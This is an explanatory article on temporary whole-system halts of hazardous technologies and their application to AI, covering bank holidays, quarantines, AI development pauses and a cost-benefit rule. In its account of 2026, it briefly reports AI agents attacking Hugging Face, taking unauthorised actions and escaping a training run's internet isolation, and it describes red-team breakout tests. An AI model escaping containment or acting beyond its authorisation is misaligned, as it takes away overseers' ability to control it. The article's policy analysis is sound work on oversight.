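# Temporary whole-system halts of a hazardous technology: deciding on them, carrying them out and ending them

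## What a whole-system halt is

A whole-system halt temporarily stops everyone in a defined system from using a technology, so that a danger can pass or people can inspect or treat whatever carries it. Governments have imposed such halts, or something close to them, on banks, civil aircraft, livestock and nuclear reactors. In 2025 and 2026 researchers, and then legislators, considered whether anyone could impose one on artificial intelligence (AI).

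Bank regulators call a whole-system halt a bank holiday, air traffic controllers call it a ground stop, and vets call it a standstill. The steps are much the same in each field. Someone notices a danger and decides that the ordinary remedies are too slow or too narrow. Someone with authority then orders the units to stop. Staff isolate, examine or treat the units, which then restart, usually in groups. A *unit* here is anything that stops and restarts as one piece, such as a bank, an aircraft, a farm, a reactor, an AI model, or a data centre (a building full of the computers that run such models).

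### Four features

A halt stops the use of a technology without dismantling it. Grounded aircraft and closed banks, for example, stay intact. A slowdown is not a halt, although people who draft laws do not always distinguish the two. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would force developers to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

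A whole-system halt applies to every unit in a *stated* system. "All banks in the United States" is a stated system, but "all AI" is not until someone specifies whether it includes the model on a phone, the one inside a hospital's scheduling software and the one that a foreign company runs abroad. The order may not stop every unit it applies to. *Coverage* is the share of units that stop, and *leakage* is the activity that continues through evasion, exemption or lack of jurisdiction. If half the banks ignore an order to close, the country still has a whole-system halt, but its coverage is only 50%.

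The people who order a whole-system halt intend it to end. The simplest test is whether the order names an end date or a *restart condition*, which is something that somebody must show before units may run again. A halt that was meant to end doesn't become a prohibition because it lasts for years, as the halt of Japan's reactors did. Under a proposal that California's government published in November 2026, officials could shut down dangerous AI models in an emergency but would have to rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Most plans that restrict only the building of new AI also foresee an end because, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out, broad restrictions mean going without the benefits. That reasoning should apply more strongly to a halt of use, which immediately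 takes away benefits that people already have.

Last, a halt serves a purpose that nobody can achieve while the technology runs. This is the most demanding of the four features. If mechanics can check an aircraft properly between flights, grounding it is unjustified. Much urgent, system-wide safety work fails this test and rightly goes ahead without a halt. For example, on 2 December 2026 the US government urged the country's critical industries to harden their digital systems against AI-enabled attack, but did not ask anyone to stop operating. Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes the government's statement at the time that advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same feature also excludes stops used as a punishment or a bargaining chip.

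### Three purposes

So what can people only do with the system stopped? History offers three answers, each with its own precedent.

The purpose of quarantine is *waiting out a hidden danger*. A traveller can carry plague for days without a symptom, and in 1377 the city of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, made arrivals from plague areas spend a month outside before they could enter. Nobody needed to know who was infected, because by the end of the month the infected had fallen ill and the rest were probably safe. This only works if the travellers keep apart. If one of them mixes with the townspeople on day twenty, every contact may begin a new incubation, and the first twenty days are wasted. The danger must also show itself or die out within a period that somebody can at least roughly estimate, so quarantine doesn't work against a fault that can lie dormant indefinitely.

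The purpose of closure is to examine each unit. In March 1933 American depositors could not tell sound banks from insolvent ones, so they took their money out of both. Examiners cannot easily establish whether a bank is solvent while depositors are emptying it, and the withdrawals can ruin a bank that was solvent that morning. Closing all the banks stops the run and keeps their books from changing while examiners check them. Whether a unit can restart then depends on what examiners find about it, and the length of the halt depends largely on how many competent examiners there are and how long each examination takes.

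*Protecting units* is the purpose of mass inoculation, which only sometimes requires a halt. Smallpox inoculation in the eighteenth century gave patients a real, usually mild, case of the disease, and they could infect others until it was over. When George Washington's army inoculated its soldiers in 1777, it therefore had to take them out of service in groups and keep them apart. A modern vaccine doesn't give patients the disease or make them infectious, and New York could vaccinate much of its population in 1947 with the city open. Software can resemble either case. Engineers can install many updates on a running machine, but if a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) is already spreading, it makes sense to disconnect every machine first, because a newly cleaned machine may catch the worm again from others before the engineers can install the repair.

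One halt can combine all three purposes. When the US authorities grounded civil aviation on 11 September 2001, the halt allowed time for any further hijackings to come to light, for crews to search the aircraft, and for airports to bring in new security rules before passengers returned. The time needed for each purpose depends on something different, such as an incubation period, the supply of examiners, or the supply of vaccine or patches. If the tasks can be done in parallel, the halt lasts as long as the slowest one; if one must wait for another, their times add up. When those ordering a halt don't state which purposes it serves, everyone else has to guess when it is over.

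### Measures that resemble a halt

A *ban* has no planned end. Two bills from September 2026 would ban artificial superintelligence, one from the British member of Parliament Alex Sobel and the other from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* describes both. A ban can also be narrow. Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems* reports that the US government ordered most civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer's products, but left everyone else free to use them.

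A *recall* takes one faulty product out of use while competing products remain available. In 2019, for example, regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX, and airlines flew other types of aircraft instead.

A *kill switch* usually means a way to shut down one AI model or one developer's systems. The term is loose, and *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) found that experts were still considering what an emergency stop would entail. A whole-system halt might use many kill switches at once, but someone would also have to find the systems that don't have one.

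A *development pause* stops the building of new or stronger versions while existing ones stay in use. For example, the statistician William Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and some two dozen co-authors want factories to switch to chips that can run existing AI models but cannot efficiently train new ones. They explain the idea in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

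### The AI terms

That proposal depends on the distinction between making a model and running it. *Training* is the long computation that makes a model. A developer feeds enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of numbers, and the computer gradually adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs are good. Those numbers are the *weights*, and they are, for practical purposes, the model, because anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run it. *Inference* is running the model. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the chips do inference to produce the answer, and the weights normally don't change. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable of its time.

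The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and sells access. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, and copies spread to companies, universities and private machines that the developer may know nothing about. A closed model may therefore be a single unit to halt, which its owner can switch off in an afternoon, while an open-weight model may be hundreds of thousands of units with as many owners. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) expect that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very challenging once they have reached malicious actors or the public. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro something similar about AI in telephones, laptops and networks: "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

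An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. It runs programs, sends messages and works through a task over many steps with little supervision. Agents made the debate urgent in the second half of 2026, after incidents such as the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They also make "use" harder to define, because an agent can keep working after the person who started it has left.

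Both training and large-scale inference take place mostly in *data centres*, on specialised chips. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explain that this makes regulation easier because large numbers of chips are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to count, and few companies make them. They add that this advantage may not last, since better algorithms may in time reduce the number of chips that dangerous AI requires.

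A whole-system halt of AI would essentially mean stopping inference, because stopping training alone would leave every existing model and agent running. Barnett and colleagues similarly conclude that if dangerous systems already exist, the authorities have to focus their controls on inference, and measures specific to training matter less.

### The Off Switch and the Halt

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began with technical research on AI safety and now focuses mainly on policy. Their 2025 agenda distinguishes an *Off Switch* from a *Halt*, two ideas that are easily confused. An *Off Switch* is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down sufficiently dangerous AI projects worldwide. A *Halt* is a moratorium on dangerous AI development and deployment that states enforce together, using this infrastructure,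 for as long as safety requires.

The distinction matters politically. Barnett and Scher think that a Halt is the most credible way to avoid human extinction, but they know that most governments disagree, so they ask for something smaller, that humanity "preserve the option to halt". A government can build the switch without committing to use it, and one that doubts the extinction argument might still want to be able to stop a terrorist's model. The switch could have several levels, for different lengths of stop and different kinds of activity, and a first version might work in only one country. Barnett and Scher concede that whoever holds the switch could abuse it. They hope that careful design and multilateral enforcement would reduce this risk, but in their table they still rate the scenario's risk of locking in a bad regime as medium.

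Their Halt has three stages. *Acute risk mitigation* deals with an emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control; governments could skip this stage if they acted before any emergency. A *short-term pause* of months to years gives governments time to make lasting arrangements, and a *long-term moratorium* of years or longer follows. The Halt only partly overlaps with a whole-system halt, because it covers development as well as use, applies to dangerous and frontier systems rather than every system, and might last for decades. The emergency stage is the closest to a whole-system halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, contains a draft treaty that is a development pause, since it explicitly preserves access to current, safe applications.

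The distinction between the capacity to halt and its use is useful even to someone who rejects the rest of MIRI's programme. The 1933 bank closure needed little special machinery, because everyone knew where the banks were and locking the doors was enough. For AI, the machinery is mostly missing. Barnett and colleagues graded the technical measures in 2025 and found no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but they gave the lowest grade to chips that report their own location and to monitoring consumer hardware.

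### How matters stand

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have halted all AI systems, worldwide or within its own borders. The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, have so far refused even to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus put it in November. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) need legislation before any official can order a shutdown. On 23 November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three state and federal proposals for emergency powers, none of them law.

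The nearest case is the US export-control order of 12 June 2026, after which the developer Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. The shutdown stopped use of both models and ended within three weeks. But the order itself barred only foreign nationals, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company's other models kept running. By the definitions above, the shutdown was closer to a recall than to a whole-system halt. Access returned in stages, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), with certain operators of critical infrastructure regaining Mythos 5 a few days before the government lifted the controls.

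### The cases

The table includes the 737 MAX, New York and the two AI models for comparison, although none of them was a whole-system halt.

| Case | Date | What stopped | For how long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague quarantine, Ragusa | From 1377 | Entry of travellers from plague areas | A month for each traveller | Travellers entered after the month |
| Smallpox inoculation, Continental Army | 1777 | Duty for soldiers under inoculation | Some weeks for each group | Soldiers returned to duty on recovery |
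| Bank holiday, United States | March 1933 | All banks | A week for the first to reopen | Staged reopening under licence |
| Smallpox vaccination, New York City | April 1947 | Nothing; the city stayed open | About a month of vaccination | The outbreak ended |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Great Britain | From February 2001 | Movement of livestock | Months, with licensed exceptions | Gradual relaxation as cases declined |
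| Airspace closure, United States | September 2001 | Civil flights | About two days | Staged reopening under new security rules |
| Nuclear reactors, Japan | 2012 and 2013–2015 | All power reactors | About two months, then almost two years | Restarts one reactor at a time |
| Boeing 737 MAX, worldwide | From March 2019 | One type of aircraft | About 20 months in the United States | Clearance after changes to software and training |
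| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Two AI models | Under three weeks | Partial release, then general access from 1 July |

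## Halting use or pausing development

Whether to halt use of a dangerous technology or pause its development depends on where the danger is. If it is in systems that are already running, people have to stop using them. If it is in a system that somebody is about to build, it is enough to stop the builders, and everyone else can keep using the existing systems.

Choosing the wrong kind of halt can leave the danger in place. In November 2026, just after networks for air traffic control, banking and communication failed in several countries, Nautilus reported fears of AI-powered attacks. If those fears were right, a development pause would not have helped, because the attackers already had their models. The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut customers off from both models for up to three weeks but left Anthropic free to build their successors, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on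 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

| | Whole-system halt | Development pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Everyone's use of the technology | The building of new or stronger versions |
| Which risk falls | Harm from existing systems | Harm from systems that don't exist yet |
| Who pays | Users, sellers and everyone who depends on them | Developers, investors and future users |
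| How visible compliance is | High for a public service, low for private copies | Low, except for very large projects |
| What people can learn meanwhile | Whether the trouble stops too, and what examiners find in idle units | How existing systems behave in daily use, and how to make the next ones safer |
| How it ends | Units restart, usually in groups | Building resumes, often under new rules |

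Who loses out from a halt affects whom people trust when they call for one. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to pause frontier development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called this "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars in revenue that would keep coming in while its competitors stopped. That may be unfair, but a company that asked for a halt of its own product wouldn't face the same suspicion.

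Compliance is easiest to check when a public service stops, because any customer can test whether a chatbot is off by typing a question. Training happens inside a data centre, and outsiders may not even know that a run was due to start. Large runs are harder to hide. Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips, which is hard to pass off as other work. A delay of a few weeks leaves no such trace, and neither does a private copy of an open-weight model that somebody keeps running during a halt of use.

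A halt of use can also serve as a test. If the outages stop when the models do, the models probably contributed to them, provided that the halt covered enough models to tell. Researchers can't run that test during a development pause, but they can still study the existing models. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains that *alignment* research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, goes better with advanced models to experiment on.

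### Two pauses in biology

The best-known development pause began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories feared that such bacteria might infect people, and they had little evidence on how likely this was. They had no legal power to enforce the moratorium, but Berg later recalled that everyone had observed it, despite a good deal of consternation.

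In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. They replaced it with a scale of precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some experiments researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside it. A few experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, turned the scheme into guidelines in 1976.

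A development pause suited recombinant DNA in 1974 because the technology was not yet used outside research. Nobody sold anything made with it, and no hospital or factory depended on it. The few laboratories able to do the experiments lost some months of work. AI developers in 2026 have customers, shareholders and close rivals, so the success of the voluntary pause in 1974 is weak evidence that they would comply with a similar one.

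The second case used both instruments. *Gain-of-function* research here means altering a virus to find out what would make it more harmful or more contagious. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such work on the viruses that cause influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had money to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced a special review of proposals before funding. The pause never covered privately funded or foreign laboratories, and the NIH exempted some projects.

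But the accidents that prompted the pause involved existing germs. In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax without protection and that one of its laboratories had sent out a sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu. Forgotten vials of smallpox had also turned up in a government storeroom. Stopping funding for new viruses did not address these accidents, so the government also needed measures for existing germs. For its own stocks, the CDC temporarily closed the two laboratories involved and stopped shipments from its high-containment laboratories.

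### The six-month letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter didn't ask anyone to stop using GPT-4. If the developers refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

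None of the leading developers announced a pause in response to the letter, and governments set up summits and testing institutes instead. The only real halt that spring was of use rather than development, and it was unrelated to the letter. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over concerns about privacy and the protection of children, and OpenAI blocked the chatbot in Italy for about four weeks. The halt covered only one product in one country, but the authority had legal power over an identifiable company, whereas the letter had no legal force.

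That autumn, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought it dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten, none of them argued for the simple six-month stop that the letter had requested. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not have delayed anything. When it ended, developers would have been in roughly the same position as before.

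The debaters discussed two versions that, unlike the letter's six-month pause, had a reason for when to stop and when to start again. A *surgical pause* would begin just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and would last slightly less time than the leader's head start over its rivals. But perhaps nobody would know when that moment had come or how large the head start was. A *regulatory pause* would last until governments had an agency that could examine new models.

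### The pauses of 2026

The pauses that companies eventually made in 2026 were much narrower. To understand them, readers need to know that developers train a model in stages. The first is *pretraining*, on text and other data. In *reinforcement learning*, the model then attempts tasks, often as an agent with tools, and the training process adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Because the model is already taking actions at this stage, a flaw in the isolated environment where it runs can let it affect other people's computers.

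On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), some of the reinforcement learning stopped for two weeks, and the largest planned run waited until 28 August. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following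 rogue agent hacks*.

OpenAI's next pause covered both development and use. On 20 September an agent in a training run that should have had no internet access reached an outside chatbot. An automatic safety switch failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference with tools is a form of use, and OpenAI had good reason to include it, since an agent that can escape during training can presumably escape from the same network when an employee uses it.

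This pause covered only one company's best models, so it was still far from a whole-system halt. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training and *internal* inference resumed on 1 October, so the stop on use seems to have affected OpenAI's own staff more than its customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how, during the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their enclosures and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. The company therefore kept some agents running even though the pause covered inference with tools, because it needed them for the inspection. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had patched those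 affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

Anthropic's second pause applied only to development. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of his essay in which he says that the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident lay behind the delay. Existing models stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and smaller-scale research continued (UA.News, *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*).

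In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He instead wants slower progress, so that work on risks can keep up, as he had already argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

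Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay for Anthropic, since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches is unimpressed, because outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day on which pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches does accept that the schedule changed, because Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. It is harder to exclude a possibility raised by a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the later stages anyway, in which case the delay set it back little. Another commenter points to steps that require a greater sacrifice, such as moving staff from capabilities research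 to safety. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees in this way, which seems better evidence of sincerity than a date.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. During the wait, the model may do other work, including safety research. The wait is meant as a first step towards preventing full *recursive self-improvement*, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei wants a law that would make it 60 to 90 days. The rule is neither a halt in use nor a pause in development, because it stops one use in order to slow development. This works because developers now build AI partly with AI. For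 the same reason, a whole-system halt would slow development somewhat, even if the order didn't mention training.

### Keeping the models, stopping the training

Two other 2026 proposals would leave existing models in use while restricting new ones by law or by hardware. The Sanders and Casar bill, made public on 23 September, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Like a development pause, the ban targets something nobody has yet built. On its own, it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were well short of superintelligence.

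In October, Fithian, Holliday and their co-authors proposed a stop on training that would end after perhaps ten years. Factories would switch to *inference-only chips*. Holliday told Nautilus that these chips restrict certain operations that training requires, but did not name the operations. Unlike inference, training generally requires the computer to work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, and thousands of chips to exchange those corrections quickly. A chip designer could make either step slow, so that even a large stock of the chips would be of little use for training, whether a person or an AI model attempted it.

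Fithian argues that governments could enforce a pause through the chip supply chain. One company in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one in Germany makes the mirrors for those machines, so a handful of governments could control what factories produce. Training chips that already exist would be harder to control. Governments would have to find and register most of them, with the help of sales and tax records, and then check that their owners weren't training on them. Fithian concedes that the tools for checking are still in development, but he thinks they needn't be perfect, because a cheat would have to divert a huge number of chips for months to train a system more capable than any that exists.

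This is the reverse of a whole-system halt, because everyone keeps the existing models but nobody can build a better one. If an existing model turned out to be dangerous, the new chips would run it as efficiently as any other. However, Holliday says that manufacturers could set up the chips to run only models approved as meeting safety standards. If a regulator could also withdraw approval, the chips might help to halt use, although he doesn't propose them for that.

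### What a pause would cost

Critics of a pause object first to the loss of benefits. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, tried to estimate part of that loss in money, partly because he was concerned about his own investments. In his scenario, an international agency enforces drastic limits on AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI capabilities advance at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would. In his median estimate, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately drops by 27.8%, or about $20 trillion. Frontier developers lose 69% of their value and chip companies lose 56%. The index recovers more than a third of its loss within a year, because he assumes investors overreact at first.

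The less investors in 2028 expect from AI, the smaller the estimated fall. McCluskey assumes that without a pause they would expect economic growth to rise gradually to 30% a year by 2040, when AI companies would have annual revenue of $200 trillion, more than the whole world economy produces today. When he varied both the importance of AI to growth and the need for new training runs, the fall ranged from 18.9% to 35.9%. The length of the pause makes little difference in his model. The fall is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause, partly because he assumes that regulation would keep progress at half speed after the pause ended. The model also implies a loss of $840 trillion for an AI sector that belongs to a market worth $72 trillion, which can't be taken literally. The estimate's direction and assumptions are more useful than its exact figures.

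His figures also allow a rough comparison with a halt of use. In the model, the pause reduces AI revenue in 2028 from $1.52 trillion to $911 billion. A halt that stopped all AI revenue would have to last about five months to lose the same amount, so a halt of a week or two would cost sellers much less than the pause. But users would also immediately lose whatever they do with the models, with no time to prepare, and the revenue figures don't include that loss.

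Those who favour a pause reply that it would only delay AI's benefits, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. This argument is stronger for a short pause than for a long one. Astral Codex Ten puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but the chance that a world without AI ends in disaster or severe decline within a century at over 50%. If those guesses are right, never building advanced AI would be riskier than building it, but a short, well-targeted pause could still be worthwhile.

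### Stored-up computing power

One argument against a pause, called the *overhang* argument, is that it can make the next step in AI more dangerous. AI improves because researchers find better methods and because chips become faster, cheaper and more numerous. According to Astral Codex Ten, a pause in training might slow improvement in methods slightly and improvement in chips not at all. When the pause ended, every developer would rush to use the accumulated computing power, and AI would advance in one jump instead of gradually. Gradual progress seems safer, because people can find the faults of each model before the next one arrives.

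The longer the pause, the larger the jump. If available computing power grows by 63% a year, the initial rate in McCluskey's model, developers would have about 6% more after six weeks, 28% more after six months and 2.7 times as much after two years. The argument therefore has little force against Anthropic's delay but considerable force against a pause of several years.

Even then, it assumes that companies go on buying chips at the same rate. They buy many of them to train models, so they would presumably buy fewer if training were forbidden. Inference-only chips would reduce the hardware overhang further, since factories would no longer add to the stock of chips that can train. The proposal would do less about better training methods, which researchers could still find in small experiments. After ten years of that, the remaining training chips might be able to do far more than at the start.

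Halting use raises a different form of the problem, possibly a worse one. Many chips can do both inference and training, so if an order stopped all inference but allowed training, developers could use their idle data centres to train new models. A halt meant to reduce the danger from current models could then speed up the development of future ones. To prevent this, the people who order the halt would have to stop large training runs as well, or forbid developers to reassign the chips.

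### Rivals who carry on

The objection that governments and companies raise most often is that others would not stop. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy researchers, argues that "each state and business would have a strong incentive to defect from a moratorium", and that nobody could enforce one against a large and powerful state. A developer that pauses alone falls behind, and the danger still arrives from a competitor. The plan that Fudan University summarises therefore requires frontier laboratories in several countries to stop together, under verification. Voluntary pauses also help careless developers get ahead, because careful developers are the most likely to observe them.

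Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, expected evasion too. She thought the researchers who cared least about safety would move to countries without a pause, or stay at home and train models on computers abroad. David Manheim, who supported a regulatory pause, replied that imperfect agreements can still do good, citing the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

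By 2026 the argument was largely about China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the US lead is large enough to allow some caution and that Washington has other ways to slow China down. He wants Amodei to say whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If the answer is no, defection isn't Amodei's real objection, and the dispute is about whether companies can build powerful AI safely. Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone, but his group's ten-year plan still assumes that both governments want to pause and can verify that the other is doing so. He admits that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it.

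In ordinary competition, the objection applies less to a halt of use. A country that stops using AI for a week loses a week of AI's work, and its developers can then pick up where they left off. But if the halt is a response to an attack, even a short one is much riskier. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against malicious AI. Attackers with their own copies of open weights would ignore the order, and hospitals and banks that obeyed it would lose their AI defences the same day. An exemption for defenders would reduce that risk, but it would also keep some powerful models running inside the networks that the halt was supposed to protect.

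## Deciding when to halt

A halt is worth ordering when the loss it is likely to prevent is larger than the loss it causes. As a rule in plain algebra, the people in charge should halt when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c* × *D* + *H*

On the left, *p* is the probability that the harm happens if nobody halts, *s* is the share of the harm a halt would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. On the right, *c* is the cost of the halt per day, *D* is its length in days, and *H* is any harm the halt itself causes, such as deaths in hospitals that lose a system they depend on.

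Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials fear AI agents will attack a country's payment systems and cause $500 billion of losses. Some agents would keep running during a halt, so the halt would prevent only 40% of the loss. It would cost $2 billion a day for seven days and do $6 billion of harm, so the right-hand side is 2 × 7 + 6, or $20 billion. If the probability of the attack is 20%, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 0.4 × 500, or $40 billion, and the officials should halt. If the probability is 5%, the left-hand side is $10 billion, and they shouldn't. The threshold is 10%, which is the right-hand side divided by *s* × *L*.

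The table gives the probability at which the answer changes for other halt lengths and other shares of harm prevented, with the remaining numbers unchanged.

| Share of harm prevented | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 20% | 34% |
| 40% | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| 80% | 3% | 5% | 8.5% |

The rule is mostly useful for finding out which disagreements matter. Officials who can't agree whether the probability of the attack is 15% or 40% don't need to settle it before a seven-day halt that prevents 40% of the harm, because both figures are above the 10% threshold for that halt. But they need a rough estimate of the leakage, since a leaky two-week halt is only worthwhile if the attack is quite likely.

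A sensible policy therefore also produces many false alarms. If officials halt whenever the probability reaches 10%, as many as nine in ten halts may prove unnecessary. The public may not forgive that, as the US government found after it vaccinated more than 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. On the other hand, the rule treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. Anyone who thinks society might never recover from the larger loss will want to halt at a lower probability than the rule suggests.

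### When the danger grows

Some dangers get worse while people deliberate. If a danger doubles every *d* days, then after a delay of *t* days it is 2^(*t*/*d*) times as large. If the number of computers infected by a worm doubles every day, it is eight times as large after three days and 128 times as large after a week. If the number doubles every week, a three-day delay increases it by only about a third. The formula overstates the danger once the worm starts to run out of computers to infect, but by then it's usually too late for a halt to do much good.

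Waiting can still be right if it brings evidence. Suppose that a test lasting *t* days would establish for certain whether the danger is real. If it isn't, waiting saves the whole cost of a pointless halt. If it is, waiting allows some extra harm, *X*. Officials should therefore wait when

*p* × *X* < (1 − *p*) × (*c* × *D* + *H*)

In the example, with a probability of 20%, the right-hand side is 0.8 × $20 billion, or $16 billion, so waiting is worthwhile as long as *X* is below $80 billion. Suppose the agents have already done $10 billion of damage, which doubles every two days. The extra harm is $70 billion after six days and $103 billion after seven, so the officials should wait for a six-day test but not a seven-day one. If they already thought the probability was 50%, they should wait no more than three days.

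Real tests are rarely conclusive, so these figures overstate the value of waiting. Waiting for a test is also only worthwhile if the result could change the decision. A test that could only move the estimate from 20% to 15% or 25% isn't worth a day's delay, because the officials would halt in either case. Isolating part of the system in the meantime may slow the growth and allow time for a better test.

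### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, flight software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with the fault, and on 3 December it finished a risk analysis (FlightGlobal gives both dates).

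The FAA's analysts concluded that, even with the directive, an unrepaired MAX fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes in its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The analysts expected the fleet to grow to 4,800 aircraft. The report gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as 45. The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected Boeing to repair the software by July 2019.

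The relevant risk in December was the chance of a crash before July, rather than the fifteen crashes estimated over several decades. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the FAA's estimate comes to about one crash for every 9,400 years of service by a single aircraft. The fleet of that winter would have flown perhaps 230 such years by July, which implies about a 2.5% chance of a crash in that period. Someone who believed that number could think it reasonable to wait for the repair.

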